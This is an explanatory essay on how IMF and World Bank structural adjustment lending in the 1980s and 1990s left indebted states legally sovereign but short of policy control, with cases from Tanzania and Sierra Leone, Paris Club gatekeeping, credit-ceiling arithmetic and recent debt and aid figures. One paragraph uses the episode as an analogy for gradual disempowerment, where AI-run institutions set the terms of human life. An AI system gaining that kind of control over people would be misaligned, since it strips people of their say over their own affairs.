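# Aid dependence and structural adjustment: how states kept legal sovereignty and lost control of economic policy

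## Legal sovereignty, policy control and the lenders of the 1980s

Under structural adjustment, common in the 1980s and 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank (the Fund and the Bank) lent to indebted governments that agreed to make lasting changes in economic policy. The usual changes were devaluation, freer trade, the sale of state companies and a smaller budget deficit. Many of the borrowers were African states that had become independent only a generation earlier. They stayed independent in law, with seats at the United Nations, and no outside body had the legal right to give them orders. But their finance ministers settled the exchange rate, food prices and the size of the deficit with visiting Fund and Bank officials.

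Tanzania went through this early. In 1979 it was short of foreign exchange after a drop in coffee earnings, a war with Idi Amin's Uganda and a year of floods, and it turned to the Fund. *How Tanzania started its relationship with IMF, World Bank*, an article in The Citizen that draws on the memoir of later president Ali Hassan Mwinyi, reports that the Fund's offer came with seven conditions, including a 25 per cent devaluation, higher interest rates, less spending on services such as health and education, no pay rise, and looser controls on prices and imports. The finance minister, Edwin Mtei, accepted the conditions, but President Julius Nyerere rejected them and asked when the Fund had become "the International Ministry of Finance". His government raised minimum pay and sent the Fund's team out of the country, and Mtei resigned.

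By the following summer, Tanzania and the Fund had reached an agreement. Tanzania would cut public spending, and sources at the Fund said both sides had made substantial compromises (Multinational Monitor, 1980). A year later, the Fund had suspended the $221 million loan because the government had not kept to the terms on spending and overdue payments, and Nyerere was accusing the Fund of "sabotage" (*IMF "Sabotage" In Tanzania, Says Nyerere*, Multinational Monitor, 1981).

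Nobody in the quarrel disputed Tanzania's right to decide, and Nyerere did turn the IMF away, but doing so meant going without the foreign exchange. Mwinyi puts inflation after the break at over 20 per cent and the fall in industrial output at 20 to 25 per cent. A dry spell and a jump in fuel prices hit the country in the same period, so the break was probably not the only cause.

### Legal sovereignty and policy control

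Tanzania kept its legal sovereignty, which is a state's recognised right to govern its territory free of outside command, however much power it actually has. But it lost much of its policy control, the practical ability to choose among real options and have the choice carried out.

International law sets few conditions for statehood. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states, as Zormelo (1996) points out in *Is Aid Conditionality Consistent with National Sovereignty?*. It does not require a state to be solvent. The law also recognises no degrees of sovereignty; the political scientist Robert Jackson, in *Quasi-States* (1990), a study of sovereignty in the Third World, treats it as either present or absent. His example, in the chapter *A New Sovereignty Regime*, is the Gold Coast,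 which was not sovereign because it belonged constitutionally to the British Empire. Its successor, Ghana, has been legally independent of every other state since 1957. A loan agreement cannot make a country less sovereign in law. Control of policy does come in degrees, and it can differ from one field to the next. A government may run its schools as it pleases and have almost no say over its exchange rate.

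Jackson distinguishes between negative and positive sovereignty. Negative sovereignty is freedom from interference, which former colonies received in full at independence. Positive sovereignty is the means to act. A government that has it "possesses the wherewithal to provide political goods for its citizens", in the definition Zormelo quotes, and can keep its agreements with other governments on defence, trade and finance. Jackson calls states with negative sovereignty but little positive sovereignty "quasi-states". Other governments can confer negative sovereignty overnight by recognising a country, but they cannot confer the means to act, such as a working tax office, in the same way.

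Positive sovereignty is broader than policy control. A government with able officials can lose control of the exchange rate because it has no dollars. A government with a weak administration may still choose its own policies, even if it carries them out badly, as long as somebody will lend to it without setting conditions. Evidence is needed to determine how much control a given state lost through its own weakness and how much to its lenders. Scholars also dispute whether a state that accepts conditions has given up any sovereignty at all.

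The episode now serves as a comparison for gradual disempowerment, a feared loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without anyone seizing power. People might keep all their legal rights while more capable firms, agencies and other bodies, in which AI systems make most of the important decisions, set the terms on which people live. Indebted states similarly kept their legal sovereignty while lenders set much of their economic policy.

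### The Fund and the Bank

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank both date from the 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and both are based in Washington. The Fund lends foreign currency to members that cannot cover their payments abroad. It expects repayment fairly soon, so it looks for policies that will close the gap within a few years: less public borrowing, tighter credit and often a weaker currency. A facility created in 1975 allowed ten years for repayment instead of the usual five, according to the IMF's *Looking to the Future*.

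The Bank lends for development. Its charter limits it to specific projects except in special circumstances, and for decades its loans mostly paid for things like roads, power plants and farming schemes. The Bank and the Fund offered poor countries very different terms, even when both were lending cheaply. In the mid-1980s the International Development Association, the Bank's arm for its poorest members, charged no interest and gave borrowers fifty years to repay, with no principal due for the first ten. The Fund's cheapest loans ran for ten years, with no principal due for the first five and a half, according to the IMF's official history.

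The Fund's founders argued over how far it should look into a borrower's affairs. The United States, which expected to be the main contributor, wanted it to have "wide discretionary and policing powers" (cited in Zormelo). Britain, which expected to borrow, and the other governments at the talks resisted. The original articles therefore referred only to "adequate safeguards" for the Fund's money. But the Fund began attaching conditions to its loans in the 1950s, and its members wrote the practice into the articles in 1969.

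A member's votes in the Fund depend mostly on its quota, which also determines what it pays in, while votes in the Bank depend mostly on shares. In the mid-1980s, sixty of the Fund's poorest members, excluding China and India, held combined quotas of 4.2 billion special drawing rights. (The special drawing right, or SDR, is the Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.20 in 1986.) China and India held 4.6 billion. Sub-Saharan Africa supplied two of the directors on the Executive Board, which approves the Fund's loans. Some decisions need 85 per cent of the vote, which gives the United States a veto. In December 1979 the Fund's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, proposed selling some of its gold and using the income to make its loans cheaper. He dropped the plan the next year because it needed American support and American law was an obstacle. Governments with few votes sought help from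 governments with many. Nyerere once asked Margaret Thatcher to use her influence with the Fund, according to the catalogue entry for the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 record of conversation (MT, President Nyerere of Tanzania)*.

In *The Silent Revolution*, the IMF's official history of these years, James Boughton writes that countries that borrow "must sacrifice some policy autonomy" and that the Fund has become to some extent an agent of an unequal distribution of economic power. That is a substantial admission from inside the institution. He adds that the Fund's help has in many cases restored borrowers' autonomy. This claim has some merit, since a government that cannot pay for fuel or medicine has few real options to lose. Whether a particular loan widened or narrowed those options depends on what the government could have done without it.

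### From project loans to governance conditions

Before 1980 the Bank largely left a borrower's general economic policy alone. Its articles barred it from interfering in members' internal affairs, and it expected governments to pick the projects. Another reason, according to Williams (2000) in *Aid and sovereignty*, is that until the 1970s most economists attributed development to investment, technology, schooling and health, and did not think a country's macroeconomic policy or institutions were decisive. The Bank gave broader support to a few governments, notably India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, but saw these loans as exceptions. The Fund set similar limits. In 1968 its staff and many of its directors argued that conditions on taxes and public spending would look like a judgement on a member's social priorities, and that the Fund should keep to monetary policy.

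The Bank approved its first structural adjustment loan, $200 million for Turkey, on 25 March 1980. It had been preparing this as a "program loan", meaning general support for a government rather than finance for a dam or a road. On 1 February Ernest Stern, the senior vice-president for operations, advised against advertising the loan as "lending for structural adjustment", but on 6 March a loan officer proposed nearly that name, according to papers listed in the World Bank's *First Structural Adjustment Loan approved*. Jacqueline Best's *What came before* counts a loan to Senegal, later described as carrying thirty-two conditions, as the first structural adjustment loan, but the Bank's dated papers suggest that Turkey's came first. In such cases the Bank was already waiting for borrowers to reach agreement with the Fund. Its president, Robert McNamara, told German officials in this period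 that large loans to Turkey could go to the Bank's board after Turkey had done so, according to a World Bank record.

In 1981 the Bank published a general argument for this kind of lending in Africa, *Accelerated Development in Sub-Saharan Africa*, usually called the Berg report after its author, the economist Elliot Berg. Berg recommended that governments produce more for export, shrink the public sector and treat farmers better, and he thought this would benefit almost any African economy. McNamara had regarded the mix of public and private ownership as a country's own choice, but Berg held that public ownership was inefficient in itself, as did Anne Krueger, who became the Bank's chief economist soon afterwards. In 1963 Berg had written that it was "not the business of outsiders" to quarrel with the goals of African socialists. His report now urged African governments to give less attention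 to "political consolidation" and more to "the efficiency of resource use", though it conceded that some reforms would be "politically thorny".

Best interprets the change as a shift in what counted as politics and what counted as economics, and her interpretation fits the record well. The Bank's articles still barred it from politics, but its staff had come to regard prices, taxes, state companies and later labour law as economic matters, and therefore as proper subjects for a loan agreement. The Fund's staff did the same, beginning with the budget conditions they had thought improper in 1968.

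African governments might have ignored the advice if other money had been easy to find. In 1982 a debt crisis broke out as one developing country after another found that it could not service its debts from the late 1970s. World interest rates had risen, export prices had fallen relative to import prices, and demand in the industrial countries was weak. IMF historian Boughton also cites unsustainable domestic policies. A debtor could default or cut its deficit to a size that someone would finance. The idea of a debtors' cartel to force creditors to accept less never got beyond general expressions of desire. Creditors dealt with each country separately and offered money to those willing to adjust.

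The Fund's poorest members could hardly afford its ordinary loans. Between 1977 and 1981 it lent about SDR 3 billion to 55 of them through a Trust Fund, at 0.5 per cent interest, and required little more than a reasonable effort to correct their payments problems. It then let the scheme lapse. In April 1985 India's finance minister, V.P. Singh, suggested lending the repayments to poor countries again. The idea was popular, but the conditions were disputed because senior Fund staff believed that the old loans had been too lenient and had let governments put off adjustment. Mtei, the minister who had resigned in Dar es Salaam, now sat on the Fund's board and spoke for the low-income countries. He argued that inadequate and late financing was the main cause of failed programmes in Africa. The American director, Charles Dallara, replied that the cause was a lack of progress on policy.

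Mtei lost most of this argument. The Structural Adjustment Facility, which the board created on 26 March 1986, kept the cheap terms of the Trust Fund but tied the money to detailed policy commitments. The Americans had also wanted the Fund and the Bank to negotiate each programme jointly, but other large members would not agree. The compromise was a "policy framework paper", a medium-term plan that the government was supposed to draft with help from Fund and Bank staff. In practice, according to the IMF's history, the staff wrote the first draft and the government helped to refine it. A much larger Enhanced Structural Adjustment Facility followed in 1987.

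After 1989 lenders and donors extended their conditions from economic policy to how countries were governed. Zormelo explains that the collapse of communism in eastern Europe had removed much of the strategic reason for supporting friendly regimes whatever their conduct, and it left no rival power to object. In June 1990 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, linked economic success to honest government and political pluralism. Britain's aid ministry soon defined good governance to include sound economic policy, freedom of expression, human rights and the avoidance of excessive military spending. The Bank and the Fund took up public administration, the courts, decentralisation and military budgets. The Bank did not call openly for multi-party elections, partly because of its articles of agreement and partly because it doubted that democracies managed their economies better. Many other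 donors, however, made progress towards democracy a condition of aid. Zormelo, writing in 1996, found no clear evidence that democracy made development goals easier to reach.

Williams thinks the justification for these demands came from the idea of sovereignty itself. By the time the colonies became independent, a sovereign government had a duty to raise its people's standard of living, so donors who judged a government corrupt, brutal or incompetent could claim to be doing for the people what their rulers had failed to do. That explains why lenders felt entitled to ask for so much. Governments had to listen because by the early 1990s many of them could not function without aid.

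## Debt, aid and the loss of other sources of money

A government that imports fuel, medicine and spare parts has to pay for them in dollars or another currency that foreign suppliers accept. That currency can come from exports, money sent home by workers abroad, foreign investment, aid, loans or the country's reserves. In the early 1980s many poor countries lost several of these sources within a few years. Most of the money still available came from the IMF, the World Bank and the governments of rich countries.

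### How governments ran out of lenders

The trouble often started when the world price of an export such as coffee or copper fell. The same tonnage brought in fewer dollars, but the country still needed as much oil as before. A government that expected the price to recover had good reason to borrow in the meantime. Interest rates then rose, which made new loans more expensive and raised payments on existing variable-rate loans. Debt service took a growing share of export earnings, even in countries that had stopped borrowing.

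*The Paris Club, 1978-1983* (Rieffel 1984) describes what governments tried next. Rieffel was the US Treasury's technical expert on debt relief in those years, so he wrote from the creditors' side. Some governments looked for a friendly creditor who would make a special deal. Those that depended heavily on aid asked their donors for quick cash instead of project money. Between 1978 and 1981, Jamaica got its commercial banks to roll over what it owed them. These measures gave governments time, but only while somebody kept putting in more money, and at some point the creditors decided the amount was excessive.

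Unpaid bills then piled up, and banks had little reason to lend to a government already behind on its old loans. Arrears also changed who the creditors were. Many private loans carried a guarantee from an export credit agency, a public body that insures a rich country's sales abroad. When the borrower missed a payment, the agency paid the lender, and the debt became one between governments. Borrowers often did not know which of their debts were guaranteed, because lenders feared that borrowers would pay those debts last if they were told. In 1983 Brazil estimated that it would have to negotiate about $2.3 billion of its payments with creditor governments. The creditors counted $3.8 billion, and guaranteed loans accounted for most of the difference.

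By the mid-1980s governments in sub-Saharan Africa were paying much less than they owed, but the payments were still heavy. In 1984 debt service took an average of 22 per cent of their export earnings, according to Bank figures cited in *International Financial Institutions and Economic Policy Reform in Sub-Saharan Africa* (1988). The amount due was higher, because the 22 per cent excludes arrears, write-downs and rescheduled payments (those that creditors agreed to postpone). Between 1980 and 1985, officials from 18 governments in the region made 41 trips to Paris and rescheduled $7.1 billion owed to other governments. Eleven countries rescheduled another $5.9 billion with commercial banks. The total of $13 billion excludes arrears, but it may count some payments twice because some governments went to Paris more than once.

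The Soviet Union offered little alternative. Ghana's leaders approached Moscow in 1982 and were told to get the best deal they could from the Fund "without betraying the revolution". Madagascar's president also asked for Soviet help but obtained only limited debt relief.

### Aid dependence

Aid replaced part of the lost money. According to Williams, aid to sub-Saharan Africa rose from 3.4 per cent of the region's national income in 1980 to 16.3 per cent in 1994. These figures cover grants and cheap loans from governments and international agencies but exclude aid from charities. The Bank called a country highly aid-dependent if aid exceeded 10 per cent of its national income. Fourteen countries met that definition in 1980 and 34 in 1994. Most of the 34 were African, but they also included Haiti, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Nepal. In at least thirteen countries, including Tanzania, Malawi and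 Burkina Faso, aid exceeded a quarter of national income.

The regional ratio of aid to national income also rises when income falls, so its almost fivefold increase does not mean that donors gave almost five times as much. Williams attributes the greater reliance on aid to steep economic decline. Devaluation also raises the ratio, because it lowers a country's income in dollars.

What the aid paid for matters more for policy control. An internal Bank paper of 1992, which Williams quotes, concluded that in the most dependent countries aid had become "central to their economic management, and to the continued functioning of governments". Aid paid, directly or indirectly, for most public investment and a significant part of day-to-day spending. In Malawi donors covered 85 per cent of the health sector's budget in 1990. If a government in that position had turned down aid, it would have had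 to find another way to pay for its clinics as well as build fewer roads.

The region owed a growing part of its debt to lenders who would not postpone repayment. By 1995 multilateral agencies, chiefly the Fund and the Bank, held a quarter of the region's debt and 80 per cent of Rwanda's. Other creditors accepted that these institutions did not have to reschedule. Rieffel says they did so because the creditor governments were themselves members of the institutions, and because the institutions did their share by continuing to lend.

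### The Paris Club and the Fund's approval

The Fund and the Bank influenced far more money than they lent, because other creditors and donors waited for their approval before paying. This role is known as gatekeeping.

The Paris Club is where governments that have lent to a country meet to discuss relief on its debts. It began in 1956 with talks on Argentina. It had no legal status and, when Rieffel described it, no formal members, and a French Treasury official normally took the chair. Commercial banks dealt with their own loans separately, in a group known as the London Club. A Paris negotiation was usually over within 36 hours. Before it could start, the debtor had to show that it would default without relief, using a forecast of its foreign exchange for the coming year. It also needed a loan agreement that the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had already approved.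 Small IMF loans that demanded no real change of policy did not count.

Rieffel writes that the creditors were "buying" the economic programme with their debt relief. They thought that relief without better policies would be wasted, and the Fund had more expertise than any other international organisation in judging which policies would improve a country's balance of payments. Poland did not belong to the Fund when it asked for relief in 1981, so the creditors had to negotiate policy with it themselves. Rieffel calls such attempts frustrating and "probably doomed to fail". The creditors also distrusted one another. A government that granted relief on its own could end up financing the debtor's payments to the other creditors, and a common programme made it easier to share the burden.

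The creditors made some exceptions. In 1980 they opened talks with Nicaragua before it had an agreement with the Fund, to give the new Sandinista government the benefit of the doubt. The United States and several others then blocked any discussion of terms. Nobody signed a Paris Club agreement, but major creditors other than the United States gave relief separately. Commercial banks also rescheduled several countries' debts without waiting for the Fund. Creditors kept closer to the rule with Iran, taking no action on its debts partly because it was reluctant to seek a Fund programme and partly because of non-financial concerns, according to an undated World Bank note on the Club's business.

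The rule was hardest on governments that had already stopped paying. Relief would have cleared their arrears, but they could not get it until they had reached an agreement with the Fund. If they were behind on payments to the Fund itself, it refused to negotiate a programme with them or even to advise them. According to the IMF's official history, Michel Camdessus, the managing director, and Onno Ruding, the Dutch finance minister, agreed in the spring of 1988 that this policy was counterproductive. Camdessus had also dealt with the problem as chairman of the Paris Club, a post he held until 1984.

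The Fund in turn depended on the creditors. Its staff wanted to show the Executive Board a forecast in which the country had enough money to cover its needs, but the creditors would not say how much relief they would give until the board had approved the loan. In 1983 the board approved a loan to Zaire on the condition that it would take effect only after the Paris Club had agreed its terms for debt relief. The Fund was therefore acting partly on behalf of the governments whose money it released, and those governments also held most of the votes on its board.

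Aid donors followed a less formal practice, but the result was similar. Williams writes that a country without agreements with the Fund and the Bank was extremely unlikely to receive aid from individual governments. He also cites an estimate that the Bank was gatekeeper for 75 per cent of aid to sub-Saharan Africa, but he gives no source for the figure, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

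### What a small Fund loan could release

An invented example shows why a government might accept a long list of conditions for a small loan. Suppose a country earns 120 a year from exports and spends 90 on essential imports and 30 on debt service, so it breaks even. Then export prices fall and it earns only 100, while higher interest rates and emergency borrowing raise its debt service to 45. It now needs 135, which is 35 more than it earns.

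The Fund offers a loan of 5. If the government signs, the Paris Club will postpone 15 of its debt service and donors will release 15 in aid, which closes the gap. All 35 depends on the signature, but only 5 of it is the Fund's own money. The other 30, or six-sevenths, comes from creditors and donors. (Rieffel would put the gap at 15, because he counts Fund loans and aid as money the country already has.)

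| | Signs | Refuses and protects imports | Refuses and pays its debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export earnings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fund loan | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Aid | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| Debt service paid | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Debt service postponed by agreement | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| New arrears | 0 | 35 | 0 |

A government that refuses and still pays its debts has to cut essential imports by almost 40 per cent, which few governments would survive. Default looks much better on these figures, because the country could import as much as before. If it stopped paying its creditors altogether, it would also have 10 left over.

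But the figures leave out what the creditors might do next. Rieffel thinks debtors kept paying something because they feared a sudden and perhaps lengthy break in trade and finance. If foreign suppliers stopped selling on credit, or exports fell because factories could not get parts, the 10 could disappear quickly. Any loss above that would cut into essential imports, and the country would have no aid to make it up. A government with larger reserves, or with exports that buyers could not easily find elsewhere, could take the risk more safely.

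Signing had a drawback besides the conditions. The Paris Club mostly postponed payments at this time, so the 15 would fall due later. If exports had not recovered by then, the government would need another agreement with the Fund.

### Domestic mismanagement and outside shocks

Lenders and borrowers disagreed about how far these governments had caused the crisis, and a good deal of lending depended on the answer. A country hit by a temporary fall in prices mainly needed a loan to get through it, but if its own policies kept it short of foreign exchange, more money might only delay changing them.

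The timing of the debt crises suggests that outside shocks caused them. Eighteen African governments asked for relief in Paris within six years, and so did Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, which had little in common with them politically. None of these governments controlled world interest rates or the price of its exports. Many of the policies that lenders later blamed, such as subsidies and low official prices for farmers' crops, were already in place in the 1970s, when the same governments could still borrow.

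But those policies did make matters worse. A farmer who gets a fraction of the world price for his cocoa will grow less of it or smuggle it over the border, whatever that price is. An overvalued currency makes imports artificially cheap and exports unprofitable. Countries that had followed these policies for years had fewer exports and smaller reserves when the shock came.

The creditors had also lent carelessly. American agencies were supposed to have a "reasonable assurance of repayment" before they lent, but Rieffel admits that foreign policy had overridden this requirement a number of times. One of his examples is military credit to Sudan and Zaire. Loans like these added to a country's debt service without increasing its exports.

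The causes can be hard to separate even in a single case, such as Senegal's. Senegal began to have trouble with its debts in 1980, but some creditors argued that its forecasts did not yet show an imminent default. Arrears then built up, and it signed its first Paris Club agreement in October 1981. Rieffel thinks earlier relief might have made the crisis shorter and less painful, but he finds it just as likely that Senegal would have used the relief to postpone reforms.

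Outside shocks probably explain why so many countries got into trouble at the same time, while domestic policy and bad loans help explain why some of them stayed in it. This partly supports both sides of the argument between Mtei and Dallara on the Fund's board, but it does not justify treating late and inadequate finance as a minor problem.

### Debt and aid in 2025 and 2026

Creditors eventually accepted that postponing payments was not enough for the poorest debtors. After the crisis of the 1980s they began to cancel some debts, and in 1996 a G7 summit in Lyon set up a wider scheme for heavily indebted poor countries, according to the Paris Club.

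Poor countries have since borrowed heavily again. The external debt of all developing countries reached a record $9.4 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries' External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026). In the countries poor enough to qualify for the Bank's cheapest loans, debt grew 8.1 per cent to $1.3 trillion. A weaker dollar caused some of the increase in developing countries' public debt by raising the dollar value of debts in other currencies.

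Private lenders are willing to lend, unlike in the mid-1980s, but they charge high interest. The poorest countries paid an average of 8.2 per cent on new loans from private creditors in 2025, the highest rate since 1989, and 9.4 per cent on new bonds. Interest on official loans was 5.5 percentage points lower than on private ones, compared with 3.4 points lower in 2016. A finance minister who dislikes the Fund's terms may therefore be able to sell bonds instead, but the interest will take money from the rest of the budget. The Bank also remains an important lender, and was the largest source of net new finance for the 78 most vulnerable countries, according to the World Bank (2025).

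Aid, by contrast, fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025 to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record. These are preliminary figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported in El País' *La ayuda al desarrollo registra el mayor desplome de su historia* (2026). American aid fell by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three-quarters of the decline. The Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development in July 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Global aid plunges 23pc to record low in 2025* (2026).

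Aid that governments gave directly to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 per cent in 2025, more than the average, and the OECD expected another fall of 11.6 per cent in 2026, according to Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation*. Together these falls would reduce this aid by about 35 per cent in two years. The forecast for aid worldwide has also worsened, from a 5.8 per cent drop in the OECD's April figures to a 6.9 per cent drop in RTP's *Ajuda ao Desenvolvimento deve cair este ano 6,9%* (2026), published in June.

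Aid dependence has lasted longest in particular services, such as health care. The Bretton Woods Project's *Breaking free from the aid trap*, an opinion piece hostile to both the Fund and the Bank, reports that donors pay for up to 20 per cent of health care in most countries of the region, and cites a 2020 study that put their share in Malawi as high as 60 per cent. Zawya reports that Malawi's external health funding is now falling by more than 40 per cent. The government has no vote on these cuts. In the 1980s donors could obtain policy changes by offering aid or threatening to withhold it. A donor that stops giving aid gives up that influence, but the clinics still lose their money.

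China has become a major lender to poor countries but is not a member of the Paris Club. By 2013 the IMF was calling for a clearer way of dealing with government creditors outside the Club, whose role was growing. One of these creditors could block the Fund's own lending by refusing to settle. The IMF's *Reforming the Fund’s Policy on Non-Toleration of Arrears to Official Creditors* (2015) set out narrow circumstances in which the Fund could lend anyway, for example when the debtor was negotiating in good faith and the creditor would not accept terms that fitted the Fund's programme.

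The Paris Club still requires a debtor to have a current Fund programme, and it bases the amount of relief on the financing gap identified in the programme. The debtor must also seek terms at least as favourable from its other creditors. According to the Paris Club, the G20's Common Framework, which also covers China, has adopted this second requirement. So a government can now borrow from China or the bond market without the Fund's approval, but if it cannot repay, it will probably still need a Fund programme before its creditors agree to relief.

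## How a conditional loan set policy

Under a Fund programme, a government received a loan in exchange for changing its policies. It got part of the money at the start and the rest over the next year or more, provided it kept to a list of conditions. It needed another payment every few months, which gave the Fund another chance to examine the government's policies.

The Fund's first loan, to France in 1947, had no conditions except a repayment schedule. Its first conditional arrangement was with Peru in 1954, according to *Lending for Adjustment and Growth*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. In 1957 the Fund set limits on the domestic assets of Paraguay's central bank and on two kinds of government spending, and payments would stop automatically if Paraguay breached any of the three. In September 1958 Bolivia became the first country to lose a scheduled payment for failing to carry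 out agreed policies. By 1964 nearly all the Fund's larger loans had a clause like Paraguay's.

### From the request to the last payment

Sierra Leone borrowed from the IMF in 1979, and the records of that loan are unusually frank. The country had a severe shortage of foreign exchange, which the IMF blames mainly on years of weak control over spending, and it was about to spend heavily on hosting a summit of African leaders. The government wanted a larger loan than its 1977 one, under which it had overspent and had not drawn the last instalment.

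A programme begins with a mission, a team of Fund economists who visit the capital, go through the accounts with the finance ministry and the central bank, and negotiate the terms. In Sierra Leone this took well over a year, because the staff wanted a devaluation and the government did not. After President Siaka Stevens met the Fund's acting head in Washington in 1978, his government agreed to devalue by 5 per cent at once and another 15 per cent within two months. It made the first devaluation but then decided against the second "for political and social reasons". Another mission and a meeting with Stevens in Zurich failed to change his mind. The head of the mission, Rattan Bhatia, then suggested accepting the government's own plan, which relied on spending cuts, and Jacques de Larosière, the managing director, agreed.

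In a letter of intent to the Fund, the government sets out the agreed terms, including what it has already done and what it plans to do. The letter presents the policies as the government's own, although they were negotiated with the Fund. It can be very detailed. Yugoslavia's 1984 letter had 24 paragraphs and came with nine technical notes on matters such as bank interest rates and public sector prices.

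The managing director then decides whether to recommend the loan to the Executive Board. He is supposed to recommend it only if he expects the government to carry out the programme, and he may want the government to act first. Sierra Leone's government knew that its programme would draw criticism, so it cut spending and slowed the growth of credit before the board met.

At the November 1979 meeting, the Dutch director, Onno Ruding, argued that the programme was too weak and would encourage other countries to ask for easy terms. He proposed cutting the first payment from SDR 9 million to SDR 6.9 million until the Fund had reviewed progress in January. The directors for the seven largest industrial economies all supported him, while several directors from developing countries defended Sierra Leone. By then directors with 53 per cent of the votes opposed the original proposal. De Larosière looked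 for a compromise, and the board settled on SDR 7.5 million. The two proposals differed by about $2.7 million, but both sides thought they were deciding how much the Fund could demand of a borrower.

After the first payment, the rest of a conditional loan depends on targets and reviews. Sierra Leone carried out its programme, drew the full SDR 17 million and repaid it on schedule. It had obtained the loan without the further devaluation the staff had sought, but it had accepted spending cuts that de Larosière himself warned could take the economy "to the verge of very great difficulties".

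When a government misses a binding condition, it cannot draw the next instalment unless the board grants a waiver excusing the breach. Yugoslavia missed some conditions in 1984 but received waivers and drew its whole loan. The Fund suspended Tanzania's programme after the country had drawn SDR 40 million in October 1980, and Tanzania never received the other SDR 140 million on offer.

### Prior actions, performance criteria and benchmarks

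A prior action is a step that the government must take before the board approves the loan or a later payment. In the 1980s it was often a devaluation. Exchange rates were usually too sensitive to put in a performance criterion, since anyone who knew the date of a devaluation could sell the currency beforehand. The government often put its later commitments in a separate letter, which only the Fund's management and a few senior staff saw. The Executive Board did not see it, and the borrower's own parliament almost certainly knew no more.

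Some prior actions required a vote in parliament. In 2010 Romania's constitutional court struck down pension measures in the country's programme. A few months later the Fund made parliamentary approval of pension reform a prior action, and the law eventually passed over the president's objection, as Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King report in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (2016). Parliament was legally free to reject the reform, but the next payment depended on its approval.

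A performance criterion is a target that the government must meet to draw the next instalment. A typical one is a ceiling on bank lending to the government at the end of each quarter. Some criteria required a specific reform instead of setting a number. Yugoslavia, for instance, had to lift a price freeze by 1 May 1984.

A structural benchmark is a reform that the Fund uses to judge progress, such as publishing a plan to sell state companies by a certain date. Missing a benchmark does not automatically stop the lending. The Fund's staff decide how much it matters, so a benchmark is less strict than a performance criterion but leaves the government more dependent on the staff's judgement.

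The timing of payments also affected how much influence the Fund had. *The changing nature of IMF conditionality* (Polak 1991), by an economist who had directed the Fund's research for more than twenty years, compared its two low-interest lending facilities for poor countries. The Structural Adjustment Facility paid out once a year, so after each payment the Fund had no leverage over the government until they negotiated the next year's letter. If the government had done badly, the Fund could then insist on prior actions, and many months often passed before the next payment. The Enhanced Structural Adjustment Facility had stricter conditions and paid every six months, while ordinary Fund loans paid every quarter.

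### How a credit ceiling fixes a budget

A credit ceiling is a single number that can determine how much a government can spend. The method for setting it comes from a model that Polak published in 1957, which became the basis of the Fund's financial programmes.

The model starts from the combined balance sheet of a country's central bank and commercial banks. What they owe the public is money, in the form of notes and deposits. What they hold against it is foreign reserves and domestic credit, meaning their loans to the government and to private borrowers. The two sides must balance, so, leaving out smaller items:

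change in money = change in reserves + change in domestic credit

This is true by definition. It becomes useful for setting policy once the staff have estimated how much more money people and firms will want to hold in the coming year. If the banks lend more than that, people will spend the extra money, partly on imports, and the country will lose reserves.

Suppose the demand for money will grow by 120 and the Fund wants reserves to rise by 40. Domestic credit may then grow by 80. If private borrowers need 50 of that, the state may borrow 30 from the banks. If the state also expects 25 in foreign loans and aid, and has nobody else to borrow from, its deficit cannot exceed 55. A finance minister who had planned a deficit of 75 must cut spending or raise revenue by a total of 20.

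| | The programme | State borrows 60 | Lower forecast of money demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand for money | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| New credit to private borrowers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New bank credit to the state | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Change in reserves | 40 | 10 | 40 |

The minister can stay under the ceiling by raising taxes or cutting spending, and the Fund traditionally regarded that choice as the government's. Structural conditions can remove it by specifying which tax to raise or which company to sell. Even without such conditions, the minister may have few ways of finding 20 within a year if most of the budget goes on salaries, medicines and debt service.

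The forecast affects the credit available to the state as much as the reserves target does. If the staff expect the demand for money to grow by 100 instead of 120, the new credit available to the state falls from 30 to 10, even if the target stays the same. A government can dispute the forecast, but the Fund has to accept any replacement.

A minister could also try to get round the ceiling by borrowing 20 from a foreign bank, which would leave the planned deficit intact. The Fund worried that foreign loans would replace domestic credit in this way. It limited foreign borrowing in two-thirds of its larger loans from 1973 to 1978, in more than 90 per cent from 1979 to 1982, and in virtually all of them after that. A minister could also save money by not paying foreign creditors, and during the 1980s the Fund began to forbid new arrears much more often. These two added conditions are the main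 reason every programme from 1983 onwards had at least five performance criteria.

Polak describes two ways the method could give the wrong answer. A country might keep to its ceiling and still run a dangerously large payments deficit, and the Fund would go on paying. Or it might exceed the ceiling while its payments stayed under control, and lose the money. In 1988 the Fund's staff reviewed 149 loans from the previous five years. In almost four out of ten of them, the criteria were a poor guide to what the Fund wanted to achieve. The government had met the criteria but missed its external goals in 17 per cent of the loans, and had reached the goals despite breaching some of the criteria in 21 per cent.

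Developing countries suggested replacing each ceiling with a range, to allow for error. The French director, Hélène Ploix, thought the difference "more apparent than real", because the staff would aim for a lower ceiling to make room for the margin. The board kept the single figures and continued to grant waivers for minor breaches.

### The 1979 guidelines and what followed

The Fund adopted rules on conditionality in 1968 and replaced them in March 1979 after complaints that its terms were harsh and too detailed. Under the new guidelines, the Fund was to respect borrowers' social and political objectives and limit performance criteria to those necessary to judge a programme. These were normally macroeconomic variables, such as credit and the budget deficit, and measures needed to apply the Fund's articles. The Fund could use other criteria only in exceptional cases, when their macroeconomic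 effect made them essential. Developing countries had pressed for these limits because they feared that the Fund would extend its conditions further, according to the ODI, a British development research institute.

The guidelines also stated that the Fund's loans were not international agreements, and that letters of intent should avoid the language of contracts. A government that did not carry out its programme therefore broke no treaty, but it could lose the next instalment of its loan.

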